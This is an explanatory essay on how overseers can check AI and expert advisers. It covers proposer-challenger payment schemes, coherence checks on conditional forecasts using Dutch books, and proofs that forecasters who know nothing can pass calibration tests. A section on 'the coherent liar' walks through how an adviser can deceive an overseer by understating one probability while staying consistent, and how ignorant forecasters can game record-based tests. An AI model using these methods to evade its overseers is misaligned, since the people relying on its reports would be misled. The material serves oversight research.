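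Experts and superforecasters seemed to find different questions informative, though the samples were too small to be sure. The superforecasters cared more about concrete harms, while the experts also wanted to know how capable AI systems were and whether developers had aligned them. An overseer who builds a tree of questions from one adviser's answers may therefore get only those that would change that adviser's mind.

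### How much detail a decision needs

The answer to a question can be informative about a risk without affecting what anyone should do about it. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) ask which outcomes an overseer needs to distinguish to make a decision. In their example, a company must choose between keeping its old software and deploying a new system. The company values the four possible outcomes at 10, 9, 5 and 0, and an expert knows their probabilities.

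| Outcome | Value | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives 7.60 for the old software and 7.45 for the new, so the company should keep the old. If the expert groups some outcomes together, the company assumes that the outcomes in each group are equally likely. Grouping the two good outcomes gives them a shared value of 9.5. The old software then scores 7.90 and the new 7.375, so the choice is the same and the company has less to read.

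Combining the two failures as well gives them a shared value of 2.5. The old software now scores 7.40 and the new 7.75, so the company deploys the wrong system. Each probability in this shorter report is correct. The report shows that the new software is less likely to fail (25% against 30%) but omits that most of its failures would be major.

Hudson and colleagues call a way of grouping the outcomes a partition, and they distinguish two goals for choosing one. An overseer might want the simplest partition that leads to a choice no further detail could overturn. In this example, that takes three groups, such as good results, minor failures and major failures. Or the overseer might want the simplest partition that leads to the choice they would make with full information. Here a single group is enough. If the company learns only that "something will happen", both systems score 6, and they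 assume that the company keeps the old software in a tie. The company then makes the right choice without learning why it is right.

### Why one adviser is not enough

No payment rule can make a single adviser always report the right partition. Some overseers would make the same choice whatever they learned, and for them the best report is a partition with only one group. A rule that works for every overseer must therefore give that report the highest score. The adviser can then always earn the highest score by reporting one group, even when an overseer would have chosen differently with more detail. The company could avoid this only by specifying in advance how it would respond to every possible report.

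The company can't detect the omission from outcomes either. Suppose the new software had a 75% chance of exceeding the target and no chance of merely meeting it, with the same failure rates as before. With full detail, it would score 7.75 and be the better choice. With the good outcomes combined, it would still score 7.375, as in the original example, so the company would keep the old software and see only how that performed, which is the same in both cases.

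### Paying a challenger to find what is missing

Hudson and colleagues solve this with a second adviser. In their "second opinion" mechanism, one adviser (here called the proposer) reports a partition. The other (the challenger) can repeat it or split some of its groups, but can't combine any. The overseer considers what they would choose under each version. Each partition also gets a simplicity score S between 0 and 1, which is higher when there are fewer groups. The proposer receives:

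2 × S(proposal) − S(challenger's version), minus 4 if the challenger's version changes the decision

The challenger receives the same amount with the opposite sign, so the two have nothing to gain by colluding. Suppose S is 1 minus a quarter of the number of groups. The table shows what happens in the software example if the challenger always makes the best reply.

| Proposal | Challenger's best reply | Proposer's score |
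|---|---|---|
| "Something will happen" | Splits it into good results and failures, which changes the choice to the new software | −3 |
| Good results, failures | Separates minor from major failures, which changes the choice to the old software | −3.25 |
| Good results, minor failures, major failures | Repeats it | 0.25 |
| All four outcomes | Repeats it | 0 |

The challenger repeats the three-group version because splitting the good results wouldn't change the decision and would raise the challenger's loss from 0.25 to 0.5. The proposer foresees this and reports three groups. The paper proves more generally that in every equilibrium in which both advisers make their best move at each step, the proposer reports the simplest partition that no further detail could overturn, and the challenger repeats it. The challenger's threat to add detail is enough to keep the proposer from omitting anything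 important.

The "rebuttal" mechanism adds a third move, in which the proposer can split the challenger's version further. The proposer receives 4 × S(proposal) − 2 × S(challenger's version) + S(final version). The proposer also gets a bonus of 4 if the challenger changes the decision and the proposer changes it back, and a penalty of 8 if the final decision differs from the one the proposal led to. The challenger again receives the opposite.

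Suppose the proposer says only that "something will happen", which would lead the company to keep the old software. The challenger could split this into good results and failures, which would favour the new software. But the proposer would then separate minor from major failures, switching the choice back to the old software, and the challenger would lose 6.25. The challenger therefore repeats the proposal and loses only 2.25. If the proposer instead starts with good results and failures, the challenger separates minor from major failures. No further detail can switch the choice back to the new software, so the proposer loses 6.25. In equilibrium, the proposer therefore reports the simplest partition that leads to the same choice as full information.

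The rebuttal version is at least as good as the second opinion version for an overseer who only wants to make the right choice with the least reading. The second opinion version seems better for a council that has to explain its decisions to the public, because "something will happen" is a poor explanation.

Hudson and colleagues credit Katja Grace with the idea of rewarding advisers for changing the overseer's mind. In a 2014 blog post, *How to buy a truth from a liar*, she suggested that doing so repeatedly would lead the overseer to the truth. Hudson and colleagues' version lets advisers only divide up the outcomes, which gives them less room for deceptive arguments than Grace's proposal or a debate. It also rewards brevity, so advisers don't overwhelm the overseer with detail.

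One AI system can play both roles if it doesn't remember its earlier turns. An extension of the second opinion mechanism covers cases where nobody has yet supplied the probabilities. In those cases, both advisers also make predictions, and the overseer scores them against each other, as in Hudson's earlier scheme for competing advisers.

### Image masks and unit tests

The first test of the second opinion mechanism used images of handwritten digits. One neural network, the judge, had to recognise a digit from a few visible pixels, and a second network learned to choose which pixels to reveal. After 400 training steps, the second network revealed an average of 34.9 of the 784 pixels, and the judge was right 98.6% of the time. When the second network had to choose one set of pixels for two images at once, it revealed an average of 54.3, and the judge got both digits right 97.2% of the time.

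In theory, revealing more pixels should not have changed the judge's answer. The researchers tested this by adding up to 32 more pixels, each chosen to change the answer as much as possible. Only 40.7% of the selections for single images, and 17.9% of those for pairs, passed this test and matched the judge's answer for the whole image. Checking each selection against more challenges and penalising smaller changes in the judge's answer raised the rate for single images to 90.6%, but the network then revealed 71.5 pixels. Carefully chosen true details can therefore easily mislead even a judge that is right nearly every time.

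In the second, more practical set of experiments, a language model saw two computer programs that attempted the same task and wrote tests to help a judge pick the better one. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, couldn't see the programs. When simply asked for tests, Claude Opus 5 wrote nearly 14 on average. Insisting on brevity reduced this to just under two but made the tests less useful to the judge. Prompts that described the second opinion or rebuttal mechanism led to fewer tests and more correct decisions than the ordinary prompts did. With one of them, Opus wrote 2.5 tests on average and the judge was right 86% of the time, even though both programs in each pair had bugs.

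These trials had no challenger. Opus only read about the scoring and wrote the first set of tests, so the results show that describing the game makes a good prompt, but not that the payments work. The paper acknowledges that a well-written ordinary prompt might do as well.

They then used the second opinion scores to train eight open models. A copy of each model, with reasoning turned off, served as its judge and could see both the programs and the test results. The table gives results on new problems before and after training.

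| Model | Tests per answer | Judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 3.98 → 4.98 | 85.6% → 77.7% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 5.16 → 2.48 | 94.8% → 88.6% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 4.02 → 3.32 | 91.7% → 90.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4.08 → 1.80 | 94.0% → 85.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 3.39 → 3.58 | 93.1% → 94.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.23 → 3.07 | 95.4% → 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 4.12 → 2.26 | 94.0% → 89.9% |
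| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.47 → 2.63 | 94.5% → 92.6% |

Five models learned to write significantly fewer tests. Granite 3B, the smallest, wrote more, and the authors think the task was too hard for it. Nemotron Super and Ultra hardly changed. The authors suggest that the most capable models had little left to learn, since frontier models could already do the task from a prompt.

Accuracy fell after training for seven of the eight models, and by four points or more for three of the five that learned to write fewer tests. Only Nemotron Nano's drop was statistically significant, and Hudson and colleagues describe accuracy as close to flat. Some of the starting figures are also less reliable, because about 94% of the answers from Nemotron Nano and Qwen 35B broke the formatting rules before training, and the researchers could score only the rest. On this evidence, training made the reports shorter but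 probably also removed some information the judge needed.

### What the advisers and the overseer must know

The proofs assume that both advisers have the same information, and the experiments ensured this by using one model for both roles. Suppose that in the software example only the proposer knows how serious the new system's failures would be. The proposer can report just "good results" and "failures". The challenger has no reason to separate the failures by seriousness and repeats the report, so the proposer scores 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the company deploys a system with a 20% chance of a major failure. If only the challenger knows, the challenger gains by revealing it. An overseer should therefore make the better-informed adviser the challenger. If neither knows, the fact stays hidden. This is a particular danger with two copies of one AI system, because they have the same blind spots.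 Fauriat argues that a missing consideration can enter an analysis only from outside it, for example from another witness.

The overseer must also understand why a detail matters once an AI system has pointed it out. Hudson and colleagues say their method helps when people can do this. Suppose the company's managers don't realise how much damage a major failure would do, and value it at 4 instead of 0. With minor and major failures listed separately, the new software now scores 8.175 and the old 8.10, so they still choose the new one. The challenger earns nothing by separating the failures, even if both advisers know that a major failure would ruin the company. Under the rules, the advisers can list a major failure as an outcome but can't explain what it would mean.

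## Checking conditional answers against one another

The council can compare the engineer's answers with each other right away, without understanding dams. If two answers can't both be right, at least one is wrong. A proper scoring rule can grade the engineer's forecast for a leaking dam only if the dam leaks, but these coherence checks also work for conditions that never come true and for repairs that nobody chooses.

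Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr argue in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) that people could use the same method on AI systems that know more than any human. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, however good the team is. The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than people, on positions where rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to who should win. The program's estimate of the winning chances sometimes changed by up to 69%. A beginner who couldn't judge either position could still see that at least one estimate was badly wrong.

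### Rules that need only arithmetic

The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A:

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B)

On the engineer's figures for a leak and a failure, 20% × 15% gives 3%. The rule extends to a third step:

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) = P(A and B and C)

If half of such failures would flood the school, the chance of a leak, a failure and a flooded school must be 1.5%.

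Finally, by the law of total probability, the overall risk must equal the average of the conditional risks, weighted by how likely each condition is. Suppose the engineer keeps to the earlier estimates of a 15% risk with a leak, a 1% risk without one, and a 20% chance of a leak, but when asked separately for the overall risk, says 8% instead of 3.8%. These answers are inconsistent, because the two conditional risks give a total of 8% only if the chance of a leak is 50%. The council can't tell from the arithmetic which of the four answers is wrong. If the engineer refuses to estimate the chance of a leak, the council can still apply a weaker check, because the total must lie between 1% and 15%.

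Consistency rules that involve conditional probabilities seem harder to satisfy than simpler ones. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the chance that an event would happen and the chance that it wouldn't. In 11% of cases, the two answers added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. On a check that combined P(A), P(B), P(A | B) and P(B | A), GPT-4's answers were seriously inconsistent in 59% of cases.

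### Measuring a contradiction with bets

Some contradictions are worse than others, and one way to compare them is by how much money a forecaster would lose by betting on the stated probabilities. If the forecaster must buy and sell bets at prices equal to those probabilities, a bet that pays $1 on an event given a probability of 8% costs 8 cents. A Dutch book is a set of these bets on which the forecaster loses money whatever happens. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the stated probabilities break the laws of probability.

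Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of a model that predicted a stock's return on the next trading day. It gave a 40.00% chance that the return would fall in one range, 38.33% that it would fall in the range next to it, and 81.67% that it would fall in either. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. At these odds, a bettor could buy a $1 bet on each of the two small ranges for 78.33 cents in total, and sell a $1 bet on the combined range for 81.67 cents. If the return fell in either small range, the bettor would collect $1 and owe $1. Otherwise nobody would owe anything. Either way, the bettor would keep 3.34 cents from three $1 bets, or 1.11 cents per dollar of bets.

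In general, the measure is the largest profit per dollar that a bettor can guarantee:

Profit = the maximum, over all sets of bets b with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the minimum, over all possible outcomes, of Σ bᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is the size of the bet, which is negative for a bet against the event. The profit also equals the smallest adjustment that would remove the contradiction. In the stock example, raising the first two answers by 1.11 percentage points and lowering the third by the same amount makes them consistent.

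Conditional answers need bets that the bookmaker refunds if the condition turns out to be false. With them, a bettor could exploit the engineer's 8% like this:

| Bet at the engineer's prices | Gain if the dam leaks | Gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sell a $1 bet on failure for 8 cents | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| Buy a $1 bet on failure given a leak for 15 cents | −15.0 | refunded |
| Buy a $1 bet on failure given no leak for 1 cent | refunded | −1.0 |
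| Buy a bet that pays 14 cents if there is a leak, for 2.8 cents | +11.2 | −2.8 |
| Total, in cents | +4.2 | +4.2 |

If the dam fails, the bettor owes $1 on the first bet but collects $1 on whichever conditional bet is still in effect. The guaranteed 4.2 cents equals the difference between 8% and 3.8%.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the bookmaker changes the price as the bettor trades. This makes contradictions near 0% or 100% count for more. For example, giving an event 50% and its opposite 60% adds up to 110%, while giving them 89% and 1% adds up to 90%. Both totals are off by ten points, but under this measure the second pair is more than five times as bad. That seems right, since a forecaster who gives the opposite 1% is claiming to know much more than one who gives it 60%.

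### Do coherent forecasters forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether an overseer can treat coherence as a sign of accuracy, using models from 2024 such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They applied ten coherence checks, three of them conditional, to questions taken from forecasting websites or written from news articles. They asked each question separately, measured how badly each forecaster contradicted itself, and compared that with its Brier score once the outcomes were known. The table shows the correlations for the conditional checks under the betting measure.

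| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step product, P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Three-step product | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Total equals weighted average | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The correlation above 0.9 comes from only one check on one set of questions. The rule that exposed the engineer's 8% was much less useful for identifying good forecasters. On a second measure of inconsistency, its correlation was 0.77 for the website questions but still only 0.06 for the news questions. The comparison also covered only a small selection of forecasters, and better models may simply be better at both forecasting and consistency.

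Andrews and Sarkar's newer study, published in September 2026, covers 15 models and 365,100 answers. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate sessions, about 14 events for the next trading day. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy hardly differed, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked in almost the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence separated the models more clearly than accuracy did, with 101 of the 105 possible pairs differing significantly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy.

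These results concern stock returns, and some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores but not their coherence scores. Andrews and Sarkar also measured coherence on questions about returns two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can yet grade for accuracy.

A council choosing an adviser might care about such rankings, but a council that already has one needs to know which of the adviser's answers to doubt. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven current models on the weighted-average rule, using questions with known correct probabilities. For example, a model might estimate how likely a factory is to close, then estimate it again assuming that a newspaper is careful, and again assuming that it is careless. The model also had to judge from the newspaper's record how likely it was to be careful. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus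 5.5, the first estimate differed from the weighted average of the other two by less than two percentage points on average.

Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. When the gap was large (equivalent to about 12 points for probabilities near 50%), the direct answer's average error was two to five times as large as when the gap was small. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two very different estimates can't both be close to the truth. The gap is still useful to an overseer, who can see it without knowing the error.

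The same arithmetic showed that a model had confused an evidential conditional with an interventional one. Potash asked what share of 300 batteries would have lasted if a lab had charged all of them slowly, regardless of where they came from. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67.35%, the share that lasted among batteries technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Its answers for each production line were right, and their weighted average was 60.5%, the correct answer.

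### Coffee, phone batteries and separate sessions

Small changes to a question can make a model's answers contradict one another. Andrews and Sarkar took GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model they tested, and added notes to the question that should not have affected the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes significantly increased incoherence, and the worst increased it about tenfold. The two that increased it most were a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and an expression of optimism. Adding relevant information, a news headline about the company, also made the answers less coherent.

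Asking about all 14 events in one query removed almost all the contradictions. This might help an overseer who wants a usable set of forecasts, but it is a poor test of consistency, because a model given every question at once can make its answers agree. Asking in separate sessions shows whether the answers agree when the model can't compare them.

Repeating a question and averaging the answers helps only if the answers vary. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so averaging changed little. Potash found that GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gap came mostly from changes in wording, so averaging across different wordings would reduce it. Much more of Gemini's gap remained however the question was worded.

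### Removing contradictions without losing accuracy

Coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate, but correcting an adviser's answers until they agree may not improve their accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and then adjusted its answers to remove the profit someone could make by betting on their inconsistencies. The adjusted forecasts were more coherent on the checks the researchers had used to correct them, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

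An adviser can pass some checks without knowing anything. As Paleka and colleagues point out, an adviser who answers 50% to every question gives an event and its opposite a total of 100%, and always matches the weighted average. But this adviser fails the product rule, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. This may partly explain why the product rule was a better guide to accuracy.

Training a model for accuracy seems to improve its coherence more than forcing coherence improved accuracy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers trained a small model to forecast and then tested it with Paleka and colleagues' coherence checks. After training, the model did better on most of the checks but worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%.

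Forcing answers to be coherent can go wrong because a contradiction doesn't show which answer to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who says a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true figures are 50% and 40%, both forecasts have improved. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change made it less accurate.

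Their solution, published in November 2026, uses the reasoning behind the forecasts. A version of GPT-5.1 with web search forecast each question and several related ones, and wrote down its reasoning. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read each group of forecasts and reasoning and revise the forecasts together. The table compares the results with those of simpler methods on 1,587 new questions.

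| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the forecasts and the reasoning | −9.3% |
| Average of ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% |
| Smallest change that removes all contradictions | −2.8% |
| Trained model that reads the forecasts only | −2.7% |
| Language model without the special training | +4.0% |

The trained model also reduced contradictions by 82% to 90%, depending on the type. Coherence and accuracy can therefore improve together, but most of the accuracy gain came from the reasoning, not the arithmetic. The untrained language model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. Yuan and colleagues tested only opposites, complete sets of alternatives, and events that imply one another, so the result may not extend to conditional answers.

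### The coherent liar

An adviser can be perfectly coherent and still be completely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster would lose a fortune in the market, but nobody could construct a Dutch book against the forecasts, which is a set of bets guaranteed to lose the forecaster money whatever happens.

Lying coherently doesn't take much effort either. Suppose the engineer believes the chance of a leak is 20% but wants the council to leave the water high. The engineer can say 2% and calculate everything else honestly from there. The overall risk becomes 1.28%, below the council's 2% threshold for lowering the water, and the chance of both a leak and a failure becomes 0.3%. These answers satisfy every rule. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that once a set of answers passes the full betting test,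 some possible set of beliefs fits all of them, so no other coherence test on the same answers can find a fault.

Defenders of coherence checks reply that the overseer can ask new questions. An AI system that lies in one session has to arrive at the same false story in the next. Adding questions can never reduce the guaranteed profit, so each linked question is another chance to expose an inconsistency. A linked question may also force a liar to make claims that somebody can check. For example, an engineer who puts the chance of a leak at 2% must either give a similar figure for comparable dams nearby, where the inspector has records, or explain why this dam is different.

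Researchers have shown that separate sessions and linked questions expose contradictions in ordinary answers. Andrews and Sarkar found almost no contradictions when they asked everything at once, but many when they asked each question separately. They found even more when they added questions that linked two stocks or several days. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one language model cross-examined another about its factual claims, asking six or seven questions on average, to find inconsistencies that would reveal false claims. But these experiments looked for mistakes, and a model that is wrong by accident has no reason to keep its answers consistent.

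The evidence about deception is less direct. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas such as whether a user should accept praise for a colleague's work. When the researchers reworded the dilemma or asked the model to answer again, recommendations to deceive changed much more often than recommendations to be honest. This suggests repeated questioning might cause a dishonest answer to change. However, the models were openly recommending deception to a user, not trying to mislead an overseer.

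Fluri and colleagues assume that a model set on deceiving its overseer would contradict itself more than an honest one, but this is unproven and may be wrong. Two sessions with one model share the same training, so a lie learned in training could come out the same way in both. A second model may not help if it makes the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes cases in which two models both accept a false claim and reject its true opposite, so each is consistent with itself and with the other.

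Testing the hope would require models known to believe the opposite of what they say. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 such models at the UK's AI Security Institute and used them to test four lie detectors, which relied on a model's reasoning, its answer probabilities or its internal activity. They concluded that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Researchers could use the same models to test whether linked questions work any better.

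### A procedure for the overseer

A council with an AI adviser could check an important conditional answer as follows.

1. Ask for five numbers: the overall risk, the chance of the condition, the risk if it holds, the risk if it doesn't, and the chance that the condition and the bad outcome both occur. For the dam, these should be 3.8%, 20%, 15%, 1% and 3%.
2. Ask for each number in a new session. Give the same background facts each time, and leave out hopes, guesses and small talk. With a human adviser, mix the questions with others instead.
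3. Ask each question in three different wordings and average the answers. If they vary widely, treat the average as a rough guess.
4. Check the product rule and the weighted average, and see whether any gap would affect the decision. With its 2% threshold, the council will lower the water at either 3.8% or 8%. With a threshold of 5%, it needs to know which figure is right.
5. If the gap matters, don't split the difference. Show the adviser all the answers and the reasoning behind them, ask which one is wrong and why, and have someone else examine the explanation. The adviser may remove the contradiction by changing the wrong number.
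6. Whether or not the answers agree, get independent evidence on the number that is easiest to check. For the dam this is the chance of a leak, which the engineer could understate without any contradiction and a diver could investigate.

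## What an overseer's ignorance makes impossible to test

An adviser's answers can be perfectly consistent with one another and still be worthless, so an overseer will also want to see how earlier forecasts turned out. But this check has limits when the overseer has no idea of the right probabilities and judges a single forecaster on a record of forecasts and outcomes. Economists have proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can then pass any test that real experts can rely on passing, however long the record is. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls this field "strategic hypothesis testing", because the forecaster knows the test and plans for it.

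### Looking calibrated without knowing anything

Suppose the council hires a forecaster to state the chance of rain each day. The forecasts are calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, measure departures from this with a score:

Calibration score = sum over all forecasts p of (ρ(p) − p)² × n(p) / t

Here n(p) is the number of days with forecast p, ρ(p) is the share of those days on which it rained, and t is the total number of days. A perfect score is zero.

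If dry and wet days alternate, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day scores zero in the long run. So does one who correctly says 0% for each dry day and 100% for each wet day. A forecaster who says 10% for dry days and 90% for wet days scores 0.01, which is worse than zero, although these forecasts are far more useful than saying 50% every day.

Saying 50% every day works only where half the days are wet. In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who makes some choices at random can be calibrated whatever the weather does. Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives a simple version in which the forecaster only ever says 25% or 75%. With such coarse forecasts, calibration requires rain on at most half of the "25%" days and at least half of the "75%" days. The forecaster keeps track of two errors, the excess of rainy days above half among the "25%" days and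 the shortfall below half among the "75%" days, and follows three rules:

1. If there is no shortfall, say 75%.
2. If there is a shortfall but no excess, say 25%.
3. If there are both, say 25% with probability shortfall / (excess + shortfall), and otherwise say 75%.

Suppose that after 100 days it has rained on 26 of the 40 "25%" days, six more than half, and on 27 of the 60 "75%" days, three fewer than half. The forecaster now says 25% with probability 3/9, or one third, and 75% otherwise. If it rains, there is a one-third chance that the excess grows from 6 to 6.5 and a two-thirds chance that the shortfall shrinks from 3 to 2.5. If it stays dry, there is a one-third chance that the excess shrinks to 5.5 and a two-thirds chance that the shortfall grows to 3.5. The squares of the excess and the shortfall now add up to 45, and in either case that sum rises by 0.25 on average.

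Under the rules, this sum never grows faster than that on average. After 10,000 days its expected value is at most 2,500, which corresponds to an error of about 50 days, or 0.5% of the record, and the percentage keeps falling as the record grows. The forecaster does this without looking at the sky, and the method requires only that nobody picks the weather after seeing the day's random draw.

The council could also look for patterns. If two wet days always alternate with two dry ones, a constant forecast of 50% looks calibrated on odd days and on even days, but fails on days that follow two dry ones. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra describe a proof that a forecaster can pass every check on a list at once, even if the list includes every rule a computer could apply.

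### Nature against the forecaster

Other tests share this weakness with calibration. Suppose a test compares forecasts with outcomes, reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days, and gives anyone who states the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows that someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can choose forecasts at random and pass with a probability as close to 95% as they like, whatever the weather does. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proves the same for tests with no time limit, which may reject a forecaster at any point.

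The proof uses a game between a forecaster and a player called Nature. Nature picks the weather, and the forecaster picks a theory, meaning a rule that gives the chance of rain after every possible history. The forecaster wins if the theory passes the test. If Nature had to announce its plan first, including the odds of any random choices, the forecaster could use that plan as its theory. The theory would then be true, so it would pass at least 95% of the time.

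In this game, the forecaster gains whatever Nature loses. The minimax theorem says that in such a game, under certain technical conditions, it makes no difference which player has to announce their odds first. The forecaster must therefore have some way of choosing theories at random that wins almost 95% of the time without hearing Nature's plan. An ignorant forecaster can pass because the council refuses to fail any true expert. A council that knew enough about weather to rule out some kinds in advance could be stricter.

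Penalties don't keep ignorant forecasters away either. Suppose the council pays $6,000 for a theory and fines the forecaster $100,000 if the theory later fails a test that rejects true experts 5% of the time. A true expert expects to pay $5,000 in fines, so accepts. An ignorant forecaster can keep the risk of failure below 6% whatever happens, which keeps the expected fine below $6,000, so even one who considers only the worst case should accept too.

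A proper scoring rule can't show the council whether a forecaster is good, because the council doesn't know what score a good forecaster would get. Someone who says 50% every day gets an average Brier score of 0.25. That is the best score anyone could expect if each day's rain is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but a poor one if a barometer would have predicted it.

The ignorant forecaster must know the test, or at least the odds of the council choosing each of several tests. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no random strategy can pass every possible test at once. The proof that a winning strategy exists also doesn't provide a way to find it, and the strategy may be very hard to compute. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving the kind of factoring problem that many codes rely on. An overseer should be more suspicious of a good record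 if the adviser has far more computing power than the test uses.

### What the expert would have said otherwise

The proofs depend on the council seeing only the forecasts the expert makes as events unfold. Two experts whose forecasts have matched every day so far must get the same verdict, even if one of them would have forecast something quite different had last Tuesday been dry. Such tests leave out statements like Olszewski and Sandroni's example, "If it rains tomorrow, then it will also rain the day after tomorrow." Nobody can check this statement today, but a test that uses such statements can be impossible to manipulate.

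Pomatto explains how with an example about swans. An expert states a theory about the colours of a series of swans. The tester then finds the smallest n for which the theory implies a less than 5% chance that the first n swans are all white and a later one is black. The theory fails if this happens. Under a theory in which each swan has an independent 10% chance of being black, n is 29, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. If the chance is 1%, n is 299.

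A true expert fails less than 5% of the time. An ignorant one who tosses a coin to choose between these two theories is certain to fail if a black swan turns up after at least 299 white ones. Any other random choice of theories is almost certain to fail after a long enough run. To work out the 29 and the 299, the tester needs to know what the expert would predict after runs of white swans that may never occur.

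Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, apply this idea to an endless list of sequences, chosen so that every possible beginning leads to at least one sequence on the list. For sequence number i on the list, and for every whole number k, the tester finds the shortest opening stretch that satisfies:

P(outcomes match sequence i over this stretch but depart from it later) ≤ 1/2^(k+i)

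The theory fails if, for every k, the actual outcomes match at least one of the opening stretches, and the full series of outcomes is not on the list. For each k, the limits for all the sequences add up to at most 1/2^k, so a correct theory's chance of failing is no higher than that. Since this holds for every k, that chance is zero. But for any random way of choosing theories, there are outcomes for which the chosen theory is certain to fail.

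The test requires the expert to hand over a complete theory before any data arrive. For 30 days of rain or no rain, the theory must contain 2³⁰ − 1 conditional forecasts, more than a billion, nearly all of them for histories that will never happen. An engineer can't write these down, though a computer model could produce any of them on request.

The original version of the test also needs an endless record. Olszewski and Sandroni offer another version that can reject a theory after a finite time, though it sometimes rejects a true one. It can never certify an expert, because the expert might still fail later. Rejection may also take a very long time. Someone who says that one swan in a million is black can't fail the swan test until about three million white swans have appeared.

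Even then, Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. The outcomes that expose an ignorant expert form a large set in a topological sense, but they may be very improbable. Given any finite list of ways the world might work, an ignorant expert can make failure very unlikely under all of them. The test therefore deters only people who judge a contract by its worst case, and Olszewski and Sandroni don't recommend it.

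A longer record can't replace the conditional forecasts. Shmaya's *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008) proved that even with an infinite record, an ignorant expert can pass any test of day-by-day forecasts, apart from some exotic ones that exist only in set theory. Asking for conditional answers in advance still helps the council, though it doesn't provide a perfect test. An engineer who has written down what to expect of both a leaking dam and a sound one can't later invent whichever answer fits.

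### Comparing experts and assuming structure

Finding out which of two forecasters is better is easier than finding out whether either is good. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) take each forecaster separately and multiply the probabilities that forecaster gave to what happened. If the two products are f and g, the first forecaster's rank is f / (f + g). They prove that this is essentially the only ranking that treats the forecasters alike and satisfies two other natural conditions.

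Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain every day for ten days, the other gives 10%, and it rains on five of those days. Multiplying the probabilities each gave to what happened yields 0.24⁵ and 0.09⁵, so the first forecaster's rank is 99.3%. If the true chance of rain was 50%, both were wrong, but the council can't learn this from the rank.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky also report an earlier result by Al-Najjar and Weinstein. If one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a similar test will identify that forecaster unless the other's forecasts are close to the informed one's, in which case a mistake would do little harm. The result doesn't help if neither forecaster knows anything, and two ignorant forecasters can both pass a comparative test without coordinating.

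*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) proposes a contract to keep ignorant experts away. It pays each expert the difference between their Brier score and the rival's, plus a small bonus. Suppose an engineer knows only that a probability is between 10% and 50%. The safest forecast is 30%, but if the truth is 10% or 50% and a rival knows it, the engineer expects to lose by 0.2², or 0.04. With a bonus of 0.02, an engineer who assumes this worst case expects a net loss of 0.02 and refuses, while one who knows the probability expects at least 0.02 and accepts.

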